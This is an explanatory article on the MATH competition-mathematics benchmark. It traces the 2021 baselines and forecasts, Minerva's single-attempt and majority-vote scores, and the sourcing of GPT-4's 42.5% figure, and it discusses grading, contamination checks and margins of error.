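# GPT-4's 42.5% on the MATH benchmark and the comparison with Minerva

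## The MATH benchmark, its first scores and the forecasts of 2021

MATH is a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems that researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2021 to test language models. In 2023, people began citing a score of 42.5% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. This was lower than the 50.3% that Google had reported a year earlier for Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematics. Writers often attribute the 42.5% to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* or its paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results, attributes it to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft Research paper from March 2023.

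To interpret either score, a reader needs to know how answers on MATH are graded and how many attempts a model gets at each problem.

### The problems and the grading rule

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected problems from decades of American high-school contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. Many of the problems were already on the public website of Art of Problem Solving, a community for young competitors. The researchers set aside 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them, and included a full worked solution to each. The dataset gives diagrams as drawing code so that text-only models can still attempt the problems that have them.

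Each problem belongs to one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, and precalculus. Each also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, on a scale taken from Art of Problem Solving. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. The levels rank difficulty within a subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus.

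Hendrycks and colleagues say that most of the problems can't be solved by routinely applying school methods, but the difficulty varies widely. Of the 20 test problems in an appendix to their paper, one is to find the number other than 15 whose square is 225, and another is to find the minimum of a sum of two square roots, one of which contains another square root.

A short example from the paper shows what a model has to produce. Tom owns six marbles: three yellow ones that look exactly alike, and one each in red, green and blue. How many different groups of two can he make? Either he takes two yellow marbles, which gives one group, or he takes two marbles of different colours. There are four colours, and 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 ways to pick two of them. The total is 1 + 6 = 7, and the reference solution ends with the 7 in a box. (Someone who treated all six marbles as distinct would get 15.)

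MATH is graded only on the final answer. Its solutions put that answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and the grading program compares the contents of the box with the reference answer. This makes grading cheap and automatic, and the tester doesn't have to judge whether an argument holds, but a bad argument can earn full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example. The problem takes positive numbers a and b, with a > b and ab = 8, and asks for the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b). The correct route rewrites the expression as (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is never less than 8. The model they tested wrote an inequality that didn't help, dropped the denominator between steps, and then gave 8 as its answer, which the grading program would accept.

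The program can also mark a correct answer wrong, because it does not do algebra. It applies a set of formatting rules to both answers and checks whether they match. It ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. According to the paper, these rules cover "nearly all" the forms that equivalent answers take in practice. In one of the paper's examples, the reference answer is (1 − √2)/2. A model that wrote 1/2 − √2/2 would be correct, but none of the listed rules merges two fractions into one, so the program would probably mark it wrong.

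### The first scores

A MATH score also depends on the prompt. Researchers in 2021 started from base models, which are language models trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. Given only a contest problem, a base model may well write another problem instead of an answer. One remedy is a few-shot prompt, which includes a few solved examples before the question; a zero-shot prompt includes none. The examples can give only the final answers, or they can include worked solutions, which encourage the model to write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before its final answer.

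The tester makes these choices, which are not part of the dataset. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which documents a common set of tests for language models, puts eight examples before each MATH problem by default and offers worked solutions as an option, so one model can get two different MATH scores. The tester also decides how many solutions to take for each problem. A single-attempt score is the share of problems a model gets right when it gives one solution to each, and all the 2021 scores are single-attempt scores.

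The first models tested on MATH were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of mathematics exercises they had built for the purpose, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on MATH's 7,500 training problems. They could access GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but not for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. They instead gave that model a few-shot prompt of eight example problems with only their final answers.

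| Model | Parameters | Preparation | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then MATH training problems | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then MATH training problems | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then MATH training problems | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then MATH training problems | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH training problems | 5.6% |
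| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot prompt | 5.2% |

The top score, 6.9%, came from a GPT-2 model with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest model tested. Later accounts use this score as the starting point, but it is the best that one academic group could get with the models it was able to train. It doesn't measure what the biggest models of 2021 could have done with the same preparation. Even this small GPT-2 could solve some of the problems, getting about 15% right at level 1 and about 4% at level 5.

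All the scores in the table come from models that gave the final answer directly. When the best GPT-2 wrote out a full solution first, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that one mistaken step derailed everything after it. Training on worked solutions did help, since the same model reached only 6.3% without them. At test time, a mid-sized GPT-2 that received the entire reference solution except for the final answer still got only about 40% of the problems right.

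Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the test. They estimated that, if accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of model size, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The GPT-2 rows of the table lead to the same figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a factor of 15, added 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.3 points for each factor of ten. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more factors of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements".

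The arithmetic is correct, but the extrapolation rests on only four models, whose sizes span little more than a factor of ten. It also holds everything except size fixed, including the training data and the practice of answering without written reasoning. The conclusion was conditional on the trend continuing, and it concerned only what scale alone could achieve with this method. Early readers tended to take it as the broader claim that language models could not solve such problems. Clark (2021), in issue 240 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, welcomed MATH as a test that large models could not solve and put the field "a long, long way" from solving it.

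To measure human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six people 20 problems drawn at random from the test set, with one hour and no calculator. All six were computer science students at university, and four had co-written the paper. A doctoral student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of the 20, or 40%. The others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18, or 90%, had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school pupils, and missed the other two problems because of arithmetic errors.

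The 40% and 90% that people still quote as human norms are each one person's score on 20 problems, so a single problem moves the score by five points. The random choice of problems alone gives the 40% a standard error of about 11 points. Together, the six people tested got 86 of 120 answers right, or 72%, at three minutes a problem. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" says that experts with enough time could in theory reach 100%, and that even 40% would be impressive for a model.

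### The forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and the last author on the MATH paper, wanted to know how soon that might happen. In August 2021 his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that typically pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), forecasters had to predict the best score any system would have reached on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, or about $20 per person per question with 60 to 70 participants.

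| Date | Forecast for the best MATH score |
|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | 12.7% |
| June 2023 | 21% |
| June 2024 | 31% |
| June 2025 | 52% |

These forecasts looked bold at the time. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that he had expected MATH to stay hard for the near future, and he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, even at the top. His doctoral student Alexander Wei, later a researcher at OpenAI, forecast 30% by July 2025. Wei recalled this forecast in the 2025 announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, and said he had thought everyone else was too optimistic. When the group first released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

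The forecasts were much too low. Google released Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, and the first forecast, for that same day, was 12.7%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question for the start of 2025. That question resolved at 94.8%, six months before the date for which the Hypermind forecasters had expected 52%.

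The contest's small prizes and Hypermind's limit on how wide a range forecasters could enter may have contributed to the miss, but Steinhardt did not think they explained it. The limit would have made some forecasters look more certain than they were. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast MATH performance in 2026 on a platform without that limit. Minerva's score, reached four years before that date, fell at around the 75th percentile of their range. A reader who commented on his post argued that a much wider range would have been sensible because so few methods had been tried. The only results available to the forecasters, the reader said, came from fine-tuned GPT-2 and few-shot GPT-3, without chain of thought or any pooling of several answers.

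Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes the contest's target as the highest accuracy credibly claimed for a machine-learning system, under rules that forbade, for instance, training on the test problems. In a comment on that post, someone who had helped collect the human results explains that the questions also assumed no calculator. The AMC and the AIME do not allow one, and a short program that tries a thousand candidates makes many AIME problems far easier. The forecasters' starting figure of 6.9% was based on one answer per problem, while the 50.3% that settled their first question came from a vote over many answers, but both went into the same series.

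## Minerva's two scores in 2022

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports two scores for the same Minerva model on MATH. Minerva got 33.6% of the problems right when it gave one answer to each, and 50.3% when its makers let it try each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer.

### Training

The team at Google Research started from PaLM, a general-purpose Google language model available with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. They continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical text, 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics and 21 billion from papers on arXiv, an online research archive. The task was still to predict the next token, and about 5% of the training mix was general text of the kind PaLM had originally been trained on.

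The paper presents this dataset as its main novelty because the formulas in it are intact. Standard programs for cleaning web text often strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, as Dyer and Gur-Ari explain in *Minerva* (2022), Google's announcement of the model. For example, 2¹⁰ becomes 210 if it loses its superscript. The Minerva team kept the typesetting code, so the model was trained on formulas as mathematicians type them.

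The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, trained for 29 days but on only 26 billion tokens, compared with 109 billion for the 62-billion-parameter model and 164 billion for the smallest. Given the training mix, the largest model covered about two thirds of the technical text, while the 62-billion-parameter model covered all of it nearly three times. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model "highly undertrained", so its scores probably understate what the same training method could achieve at that size.

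Minerva's developers did not train these models on MATH's own training problems, unlike the Berkeley group, which had trained GPT-2 on them. In a separate experiment, they did train the smallest Minerva on those problems, and its score fell from 14.1% to 13.4% at best. The same training raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. Apparently Minerva had already learned from the technical text whatever it could have learned from the training problems.

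### Test conditions and scores

Each test problem followed the same four worked examples, which the researchers had picked from a small random sample of MATH's training problems, avoiding those with long solutions or code for drawing figures. Every example ended with a stock phrase introducing the final answer, so that a program could find the answer in the model's output. Minerva could not use a calculator or run code, and it could write at most 512 tokens.

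For the single-attempt score, the model wrote one solution by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable next token at every step. The grading program then tidied the formatting of the answer and passed it to SymPy, an algebra library, which subtracted it from the reference answer, simplified the result and checked whether it was zero. This method correctly treated 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number, which the formatting rules of 2021 could fail to do. SymPy raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score slightly, from 26.5% to 27.6%.

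| Model | Single-attempt score | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | not reported |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% (256 samples) |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | not reported |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% (256 samples) |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | not reported |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% (64 samples) |
| OpenAI davinci-002 | 19.1% | not reported |

The B stands for billions of parameters. Davinci-002 was the latest publicly available OpenAI language model, and the Google team tested it themselves under the same conditions.

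For the largest model, the extra training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. Voting also raised the score more than increasing the model's size did, since the 62-billion-parameter model with voting beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it by almost ten points.

### How majority voting works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had introduced the method three months earlier, also at Google. It has three steps:

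1. Give the model a few-shot prompt with worked solutions.
2. Sample many solutions to the same problem. The program picks each token at random, in proportion to roughly how probable the model makes it, so the solutions differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and submit the most common one.

Majority voting is usually written maj1@k, where k is the number of samples. The vote doesn't use the reference answer. The method assumes that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Wang and colleagues found that voting over 40 samples raised PaLM 540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

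Two invented problems show when majority voting works. The first is to count the positive divisors of 72. Suppose the model gets the correct answer, 12, in 35% of its samples. In the rest it miscounts and gets answers such as 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14, none of them in more than 10% of samples. Out of 64 samples, about 22 end in 12 and no wrong answer appears much more than 6 times. The vote therefore picks 12, even though about two-thirds of the samples are wrong.

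In the second problem, a car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, and the question is its average speed. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends longer on the slower leg. The tempting mistake is to average the two speeds and get 50. If 40% of samples make this mistake, 20% give 48, and the rest are spread over many other answers, then about 26 of 64 votes go to 50 and about 13 to 48, so the vote is almost sure to be wrong. A single random sample would be right one time in five.

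A whole test mixes both kinds of problem. Here is an invented test of 100 problems:

| Kind of problem | Number | Right with one random sample | Right with a vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always solves it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Like the divisors problem | 40 | 14 | 40 |
| Like the speed problem | 50 | 10 | about 0 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | about 50 |

The vote loses the ten lucky answers in the third row but gains 26 in the second, so the total rises from 34 to 50 without any change to the model. These numbers are chosen to be close to Minerva's, and other mixtures would give the same totals. On the real test set of 5,000 problems, Minerva's gain of 16.7 points is 835 more correct answers.

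Minerva's single attempt in the table was a greedy solution, which is usually better than a random one. For the 62-billion model, graded without SymPy, Lewkowycz and colleagues report 21.8% for one random sample, 26.5% for the greedy solution and 42.0% for the vote. They also tried submitting the sampled solution that the model gave the highest probability, but this scored only 23.8%.

The correct answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than each other answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance of this. If there are M possible answers and the correct one leads every other by an expected margin of at least θ, a vote over n samples is right with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)·exp(−nθ²/2). In the divisors problem, the margin is about 0.25. With ten possible wrong answers, this cautious bound guarantees little at 64 samples, but at 256 it puts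 the chance of failure below 1%.

More samples can't fix the speed problem, where the correct answer gets fewer votes than a wrong one. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove that as the number of samples grows, the score under voting approaches a fixed limit, the share of problems for which the model's most probable final answer is correct. On MATH, voting over 64 samples gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy it reached with much larger votes, so the largest model probably lost little by having 64 samples instead of 256.

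So 50.3% is a reasonable estimate of how often Minerva's most common answer was correct. This score also took more computation, since the full test required 320,000 solutions instead of 5,000. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues add that voting works only for problems with a well-defined final answer, which rules out using it to choose between 64 different proofs.

### Pass@k

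A third kind of score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. On the speed problem, where voting gives the wrong answer, pass@64 would give full credit. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% with one attempt, 43.4% with voting, and 84.5% on pass@256.

That figure isn't an ordinary test result, because someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the right sample. It also rewards guessing, since a model with a 1% chance of getting the right answer on each try has a 92% chance of getting it at least once in 256 tries. Pass@k measures how well the model could do if a perfect judge chose from its solutions. A less demanding measure is how often the correct answer was among the five most common ones, which was 64.9% of the time for this model.

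### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

To estimate how often correct answers come with faulty or incomplete reasoning, the researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's greedy solutions to 100 random problems, 20 from each difficulty level. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found such reasoning in fewer than 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average is 8% when weighted by how many problems the model gets right at each level.

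An 8% discount would lower the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to about 25%. If the same rate held for the largest model, which nobody checked, its score would fall from 33.6% to about 31%. The 30% rate for level 5 is rough. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on 20 correct answers, so the 30% would be six solutions.

The problem is worse for pass@k, where one lucky sample is enough. The 62-billion-parameter model solved about 2,000 test problems on pass@256 but not by voting, and on 270 of them exactly one of the 256 samples had the correct answer. The researchers read 25 of those samples. In one with faulty reasoning, the task was to count the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. There are 226 integers and four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Instead of counting the cubes, the model cubed 25 and 250, took rounded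 logarithms of the results, got 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and subtracted this from 226.

| What the researchers found | Share of the 25 samples |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44% |
| Correct, but with steps unexplained | 16% |
| Right idea with a minor mistake | 16% |
| Wrong method | 16% |
| Needed a diagram that the model could not interpret | 8% |

They put the share of false positives at roughly 30% and estimated that the true pass@256 score was above 68%. The last three rows, which they label as false positives, add up to 40%. Using 40% lowers the estimate to about 64%, still far above the voting score. Both estimates are probably too low, since the researchers deliberately picked the cases where a false positive was most likely.

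### Checks for memorised problems

Many MATH problems were already on public websites, so Minerva might have seen some of them in training, along with their solutions. The researchers checked for this contamination in three ways, again using the 62-billion-parameter model.

The researchers first took the 100 problems that the model had answered correctly with the largest share of the vote, reasoning that it was most likely to have memorised these. They computed a BLEU score, which measures how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100, between each problem and passages from the mathematical web pages in the training data. They then read the 250 closest passages (500, according to the appendix). Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

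Next the researchers rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved. In one, a basketball player doubles her free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth, and the question is how many she made at the first. In one rewrite, she triples them and makes 54 at the third. A model that had memorised the original answer, 3, should fail on the new version, where the answer is 6. Across 64 samples per problem, small changes to the wording or numbers made no consistent difference. Performance fell somewhat when the researchers changed the whole story, but they note that those versions may have been harder.

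The last check compared Minerva's solutions with the reference solutions. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 samples had a BLEU score of 80 or more. These were mostly short solutions, whose steps can be written in few ways. Removing the samples that most resembled the reference solutions hardly changed the voting score.

This is fairly good evidence that copying does not explain the result, though it has gaps. The direct search covered 2% of the test problems and did not include the 780 billion tokens that, according to Wang and colleagues, Google originally used to train PaLM. PaLM scored 8.8%, which suggests that copying from this older data helped little. No one ran the checks on the 540-billion-parameter model, which produced the 33.6% and the 50.3%. However, that model had less chance to memorise the technical text, because its training did not cover all of it even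 once.

### How far ahead of the forecasts

In Google's announcement, Dyer and Gur-Ari gave the higher score more prominence. Their results table lists 50.3% for Minerva next to 6.9% for the previous published best, and leaves out Minerva's single-attempt score. Two days later Yuhuai Wu, a co-author of the paper, rounded the result up to 51% on MATH in a message to a forum for researchers on automated theorem proving, and described that level as "predicted to happen in 2025" (Wu, 2022, *Minerva*).

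The Hypermind forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and Minerva's majority-vote score of 50.3% came within two points of it three years early. Eli Lifland, who had entered his own forecasts, wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the platform had let him enter a wider range.

Voting explains only part of the forecasters' error. Davinci-002 scored 19.1% with one attempt per problem, above the 12.7% they expected for June 2022. Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem, above the 31% they expected for June 2024, so it was two years ahead of their forecast even without voting.

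## Where GPT-4's 42.5% comes from and how it compares with Minerva

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without a MATH score. The main benchmark table in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers seven tests, and the only mathematical one is GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K. The best earlier result for a language model with a few-shot prompt was Minerva's 58.8%.

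The closest results to a MATH score in that document are GPT-4's scores on the 2022 editions of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two of the contests from which MATH takes its problems. GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right on the AMC 10 and 10 of 25 on the AMC 12. Both contests offer five options per question, so random guessing would get about 5 right on each. Twenty-five multiple-choice questions are too few to predict a MATH score.

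*Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper that some writers cite instead, reports on a different system. That system scored 78.2% by sampling many solutions to each problem and having a separately trained model choose one.

### The record behind the number

The 42.5% appears on the *GPT-4* page of Papers With Code 2, a community site that hosts a copy of the Papers with Code archive. The entry is dated 22 March 2023, and its listed source is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which a Microsoft Research team described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The same paper is the page's listed source for a GSM8K score of 87.1%.

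Such entries can be wrong. The same page credits a GPT-4 score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, whose results tables do not include LegalBench. Two other papers make the MATH entry more believable. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the Microsoft paper systematically evaluates a model on GSM8K, MATH and a set of science questions, although it names the model as ChatGPT. *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early tests of OpenAI's models, reports that GPT-4 beat Minerva in the Microsoft team's mathematics tests. Neither paper repeats the 42.5%. It is therefore fairly certain that the Microsoft team tested GPT-4 on MATH, but the evidence for the exact number is one database entry.

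The archive may also explain how GPT-4 came to look weaker than Minerva. The site puts a "SOTA" (state of the art) badge on scores that were apparently the best on their benchmark when they came out, and a score keeps its badge after a later model beats it. GPT-4's 42.5% has no badge, presumably because Minerva's 50.3% was already in the ranking. A ranking by score alone doesn't show that Minerva's result came from a vote over 64 solutions and GPT-4's from a single attempt.

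OpenAI's later publications don't settle whether the company ever measured the figure itself. The text of *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced a successor model, gives no MATH score for the original GPT-4. According to the chart captions reproduced in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI launches faster, improved GPT-4o AI with ability to chat*, OpenAI gathered its reasoning scores with its own testing library, *simple-evals*. The library's results table has no row for the March 2023 model. The earliest GPT-4 version listed is a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 64.3% on MATH. The 42.5 in that row is the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

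Some later citations are even looser. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) puts GPT-4 at over 80% on MATH and GPT-3 models at 40–50%, but cites only the 2021 paper that introduced the dataset. That paper came out two years before GPT-4, and its best GPT-3 score was 5.6%.

### The comparison in numbers

Minerva has four scores that someone could set beside GPT-4's 42.5%. The last column assumes that the Microsoft team used all 5,000 test problems.

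| Minerva score | Result | GPT-4's 42.5% is | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540B, one attempt | 33.6% | 8.9 points higher | 445 |
| 540B, vote over 64 | 50.3% | 7.8 points lower | 390 |
| 62B, one attempt | 27.6% | 14.9 points higher | 745 |
| 62B, vote over 256 | 43.4% | 0.9 points lower | 45 |

A test is a sample of the problems its makers could have chosen, so every score has a sampling error. For a score p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.425 and n = 5,000, this is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±1.4 points. The margin on the difference between two such scores is about ±1.9 points if their errors are independent. It is probably smaller here, because both models were tested on the same problems and tended to get the same ones wrong.

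Both gaps with the largest Minerva are far outside that margin, but the 0.9-point gap with the voting 62B model is within it, effectively a tie. But the Papers with Code entry does not give the number of problems. If GPT-4 was tested on a random sample of 200, the margin on its score would be almost 7 points, and the 7.8-point gap would barely exceed it.

The Microsoft team probably used the largest Minerva's single-attempt score of 33.6%, rather than its score with voting. Mao and colleagues write that GPT-4 "largely exceeded" Minerva, and on MATH its 42.5% exceeds only the single-attempt score. Their remark covers the mathematics tests together, so GPT-4 could in principle have lost on MATH and won overall, but the averages make this unlikely. GPT-4 averaged 64.8% over GSM8K and MATH, far above the 46.2% average of Minerva's single-attempt scores (58.8% and 33.6%). If voting had raised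 Minerva's GSM8K score by 18 points, as it did PaLM's, Minerva's average with voting would have been between 63% and 64%, too close to GPT-4's for "largely exceeded" to fit.

The usual reason to prefer Minerva's 33.6% for the comparison is that both models then get one attempt per problem. This shows which model is more likely to solve a problem when asked once, which is how most people use a chatbot. It also avoids crediting a model for gains that come from the testing method. On GSM8K, OpenAI likewise compared GPT-4 with Minerva's single-attempt score of 58.8%.

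The argument for using the 50.3% is that Minerva reached it without help from anyone who knew the answers. The best available result is the right measure of how well language models could do on MATH in early 2023, and GPT-4's 42.5% was lower than Minerva's score. The 2021 forecasting contest used this standard. Frieder and colleagues also used 50% as Minerva's score when they compared it with OpenAI's models.

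Minerva's 33.6% without voting is the score to compare with GPT-4's 42.5% when judging the models. Its 50.3% with voting supports a claim about the record on MATH, but it is commonly used to say that GPT-4 was worse at mathematics. Ranking the models with voting would require testing GPT-4 that way too. GPT-4 would need to gain 7.8 points to draw level, a little under half of what Minerva gained. That seems likely, but models differ in how much they gain from voting. OpenAI found that the training that turned GPT-4 into a chatbot made its confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right, and a model that confidently repeats the same mistake gains less from voting.

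A third option would be to give both models the same amount of computation instead of the same number of tries. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot work out how many solutions Minerva could generate with the computation GPT-4 uses for one.

### What else differed

Even with one attempt each, the two models differ in several ways. Minerva was a specialist model with extra training on technical text, while GPT-4 was a general model, which makes GPT-4's lead more impressive. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from scale.

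GPT-4 also had an advantage that Minerva lacked. OpenAI discloses in an appendix that it mixed problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. These problems were a tiny fraction of the total, and OpenAI held some of them back, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any given one. OpenAI advises readers to treat the GSM8K result as between a true few-shot score and the score of a model tuned for the benchmark. The same should apply to MATH, assuming the version Microsoft tested had the same training.

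The best available evidence on how training on the MATH problems affected GPT-4's score comes from much smaller models. Such training added about four points to the smallest PaLM's score and nothing to the smallest Minerva's. If it added four points to GPT-4's score, GPT-4 would have scored about 38.5% without it, still ahead of Minerva's 33.6%. The benefit could be larger or smaller in a model of GPT-4's size.

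Training on MATH's training problems is legitimate, but contamination with its test problems would be more serious. MATH had been public since March 2021 and most of GPT-4's training data runs to September 2021, so the data could include the test problems. For GSM8K, OpenAI took 1,000 examples, removed spaces and symbols, searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each, and found matches for about 1% of the examples. The GPT-4 report gives no such figure for MATH. Minerva's developers did look for MATH test problems in their data, so contamination is a bigger concern for GPT-4's score than for Minerva's.

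The prompt and the grading program could have raised or lowered the result. Minerva's developers described both, but the Papers with Code entry for GPT-4 gives neither, nor the number of attempts. In the notes to *simple-evals*, OpenAI warns that results are sensitive to prompting and that prompts vary considerably across recent publications.

"GPT-4" was also the name of several models. OpenAI used versions from 16 December 2022, 23 February 2023 and 1 March 2023 for its own exam results. GSM8K scores give a rough idea of how much the version and test conditions together can affect results. OpenAI got 92.0% from the base model with five worked examples, while the Papers with Code entry for the Microsoft paper is 87.1%. The two teams ran their tests within weeks of each other, and their scores differ by 4.9 points. A similar difference on MATH would be more than half of GPT-4's lead over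 Minerva's single-attempt score.

When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 on MATH's level 5 problems, it could not obtain a result for GPT-4's original March 2023 release. It used a June 2023 update instead.

### Other tests of GPT-4 in 2023

Other teams soon got higher scores from GPT-4, also without letting it run code. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 50.4% with worked examples in the prompt. The score rose to 53.9% when the team gave the model its previous answer as a hint and asked again until two answers in a row agreed. This took more than one call per problem but did not use a vote over dozens of samples.

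Google's December 2023 technical report on its Gemini models lists 52.9% for GPT-4 on MATH with four worked examples. Google ran this test itself through OpenAI's API in November 2023. Its own best model, Gemini Ultra, scored 53.2%, so Google had no reason to inflate GPT-4's score.

These results are 8 to 10 points above 42.5% before any hints, far more than sampling error can explain on a test of 5,000 problems. The likely causes are differences in the prompt and the model version. Microsoft tested an early version, while Google tested one that had been on sale for months. The scores alone can't show how much each difference contributed, but they make it unlikely that the 42.5% came from majority voting, which would normally have put it above the single-attempt results.

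The highest figure from 2023, 70%, comes from a much smaller test. Frieder and colleagues had mathematicians grade GPT-4's full solutions by hand from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 got the top mark on 28 of 40 MATH problems, ten each from algebra, counting and probability, prealgebra, and precalculus. With so few problems, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way.

The researchers chose the 40 problems from a larger sample of 138 so that ChatGPT's marks had the same average and spread in both. A January 2023 version of ChatGPT got the top mark on 29% of the larger sample, so these problems were not easy for every model. Hand grading could also have raised or lowered the score, because graders consider the reasoning and the mark does not depend on the form of the answer.

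The sample left out geometry, number theory and intermediate algebra. *Mind Meets Machine* (Dhingra, SB and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much the choice of subjects can matter. Dhingra and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MATH problems through ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, and report 82% on prealgebra, about 84% on what appears to be algebra, and 35% on geometry. They do not give the number of problems, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

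One of the geometry problems GPT-4 got wrong involves a pyramid with a 12 by 16 rectangular base and a height of 24. A cut parallel to the base removes a smaller pyramid with an eighth of the volume, and the task is to find the distance from the original tip to the centre of the sphere through the eight corners of the remaining piece. The cut must be halfway up, at height 12. The four bottom corners are 10 from the central axis and the four top corners are 5 from it. If the sphere's centre is at height h, then 100 + h² = 25 + (12 − h)², which gives h = 23/8 and a distance of 24 − 23/8 = 169/8. The required answer is the numerator plus the denominator, which is 177, but GPT-4 answered 118.

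The tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Google are a better guide to the version of GPT-4 that the public used in 2023. Given worked examples and one attempt per problem, that version solved between 50% and 53% of MATH. That is 17 to 19 points above Minerva's score with one attempt, and about the same as or slightly above its score with 64 attempts.

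## MATH scores from May 2023 to saturation

In May 2023, two months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI reported that a system built on it had solved 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) describes the system, which needed 1,860 solutions per problem. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had a model that scored 96.4% with one solution per problem.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

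The OpenAI team trained the GPT-4 base model further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to MATH training problems, only to make it write one step per line. This model produced 1,860 solutions to each test problem. A second model, called a reward model, scored them all, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N.

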